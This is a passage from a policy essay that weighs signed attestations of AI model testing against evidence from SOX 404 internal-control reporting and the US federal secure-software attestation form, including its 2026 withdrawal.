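The benefits are harder to measure. In the early years, companies that admitted serious weaknesses often named specific, fixable faults, such as too few qualified accountants, poor rules for recording revenue, or one employee doing jobs that should be split between two. Accounting research has linked control weaknesses to less reliable accounts, and one analysis attributed the link more to honest errors than to deliberate manipulation. Hirtle also found that the variance of analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks fell in the following year,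 but many other reforms began at about the same time, so the signatures may explain little of the drop.

This suggests that a duty to report on internal checks would work better against mistakes than against fraud. It might well have caught the mismatch between the version of Model M that the evaluators tested and the one the developer released. It would be much less likely to stop a team leader determined to delete a successful attempt from the log.

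### How often companies admitted weak controls

A report on internal controls is useful as a warning only if companies with weak controls admit it. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors that arose from weak controls. They checked what these companies had reported about their controls when they published the wrong figures.

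Only 32.4% had disclosed a serious weakness, according to Rice and Weber. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a serious weakness also fell over time.

This does not show that two thirds of all companies with weak controls hide them, because the sample contains only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. It leaves out companies that admitted a weakness and fixed it in time, which makes companies look less candid than they were. It also leaves out companies that hid a weakness and never had to restate their accounts, which makes companies look more candid. Some of the companies that reported no weakness had probably failed to notice it, but an undetected weakness was as harmful as a concealed one to a reader who relied on the report.

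Companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses if they were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditors more for other services. Frontier AI developers are large and need enormous amounts of capital. The findings are only correlations, but the one about auditors' fees fits the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

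### When candour costs more than silence

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, asked whether anyone punished companies that failed to warn of weak controls. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, they studied companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, comparing 134 that had warned of weak controls beforehand with 525 that had not. Of the 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

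The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse:

| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely if the company had warned |
|---|---|
| The chief executive or finance chief left within a year | 15% to 26% |
| Shareholders brought a class action | 5% to 10% |
| The company changed its auditor | 6% to 9% |
| The SEC took action | About 6%, on weaker evidence |

The pattern held even where there were signs that the company had deliberately misstated its accounts. Rice and colleagues argue that this is because executives who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know about it.

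The study adjusts for the size and length of each misstatement and for the stock market's reaction, but companies that gave a warning may still have been worse in ways the data do not capture. It also leaves out companies that gave a warning, fixed the problem and never had to restate their accounts, and these may have benefited from their candour. The study shows that, among companies that did restate, those that had failed to give a warning were penalised no more than those that had given one, but it does not prove that honesty leaves companies worse off overall.

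An AI attestation could easily create the same incentive. If a criminal uses Model M to shut down a hospital, the victims' lawyers will quote the developer's bounded statement to show that nobody tested the model for cyberattacks, while a competitor that signed a vague statement can claim ignorance. A regulator would therefore have to look for undisclosed gaps before anything went wrong, because if enforcement begins only after a disaster, the most candid statement will be the easiest to use against its signatory.

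### The US government's software form

The closest precedent in the technology industry is a form that companies had to sign before US federal agencies could use their software. President Biden ordered the policy in 2021, and the White House budget office set out the requirement the following year. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published the final form as *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024).

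The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently followed a list of practices. It had to keep its software build systems separate and protected, require more than a password to log in, check its code for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a similar process, and deal promptly with flaws that outsiders reported. A company that could not attest to everything could list the gaps and submit a plan to close them, but the agency then needed a waiver to keep using the software. A company could instead submit a report from an approved outside assessor, and then nobody had to sign. The form warned that a wilfully false answer might be a crime.

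Companies that signed the form attested to their practices, not to the security of their software, so an attestation could remain valid for future versions of a product until the company reported that its practices had changed. An AI developer could attest to its testing procedures in the same way, but test results for one version of Model M would not carry over to the next.

An early draft of the form let the chief executive delegate the signature. The next allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, which an industry coalition opposed as too burdensome for large suppliers with many products, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The final version allowed delegation again. Jason Weiss, a former chief software officer at the Defense Department, told the Federal News Network that the stricter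 draft forced top executives and engineers "to have hard conversations" that they had previously had little reason to have. But he also pointed out that the form gave agencies hardly any detail about a company's security, and that a chief executive's signature would not change security overnight.

In January 2025, President Biden said in an order published in the Federal Register (2025) that some suppliers committed to good practices yet left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software. The order called for suppliers to submit supporting records with their attestations. CISA would check a sample of the attestations against those records, and another official would publish the results and could refer failures to the Attorney General. In June 2025, President Trump removed that part of the order through the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*.

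The budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also argued that the requirement kept agencies from tailoring their demands to their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

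Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argued that any company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements, and that one form for the whole government saved effort for both agencies and suppliers. If each agency now writes its own demands, suppliers will spend time on paperwork instead of security. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) likewise predicts more uncertainty for suppliers.

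The two sides were partly talking about different burdens. CISA estimated that the form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete, which is trivial. For a company without a mature programme, the main burden was adopting the practices, but the policy was meant to make companies do that. Vought's complaint that agencies need different levels of assurance is more persuasive, although the government could have kept a common minimum and let agencies add to it.

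"Unproven" was a fair description. But seven months earlier, the government had cancelled the planned checks that could have shown whether suppliers did what they had attested to, so nobody can tell from this episode whether the form made software safer. The episode is evidence that an unchecked attestation is politically easy to abolish, because its supporters have no results to point to.

A regulator of frontier AI could check every attestation against the company's records with a modest staff, because perhaps ten companies would sign one. CISA, by contrast, received forms from a whole industry and planned to check only a sample. With so few AI developers signing, though, nobody will be able to run a study like Rice and Weber's on them. The regulator would have to ask each company what it did differently because somebody had to sign, and look for evidence in its files, such as a test repeated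 on the final version or a launch postponed after an evaluator objected.
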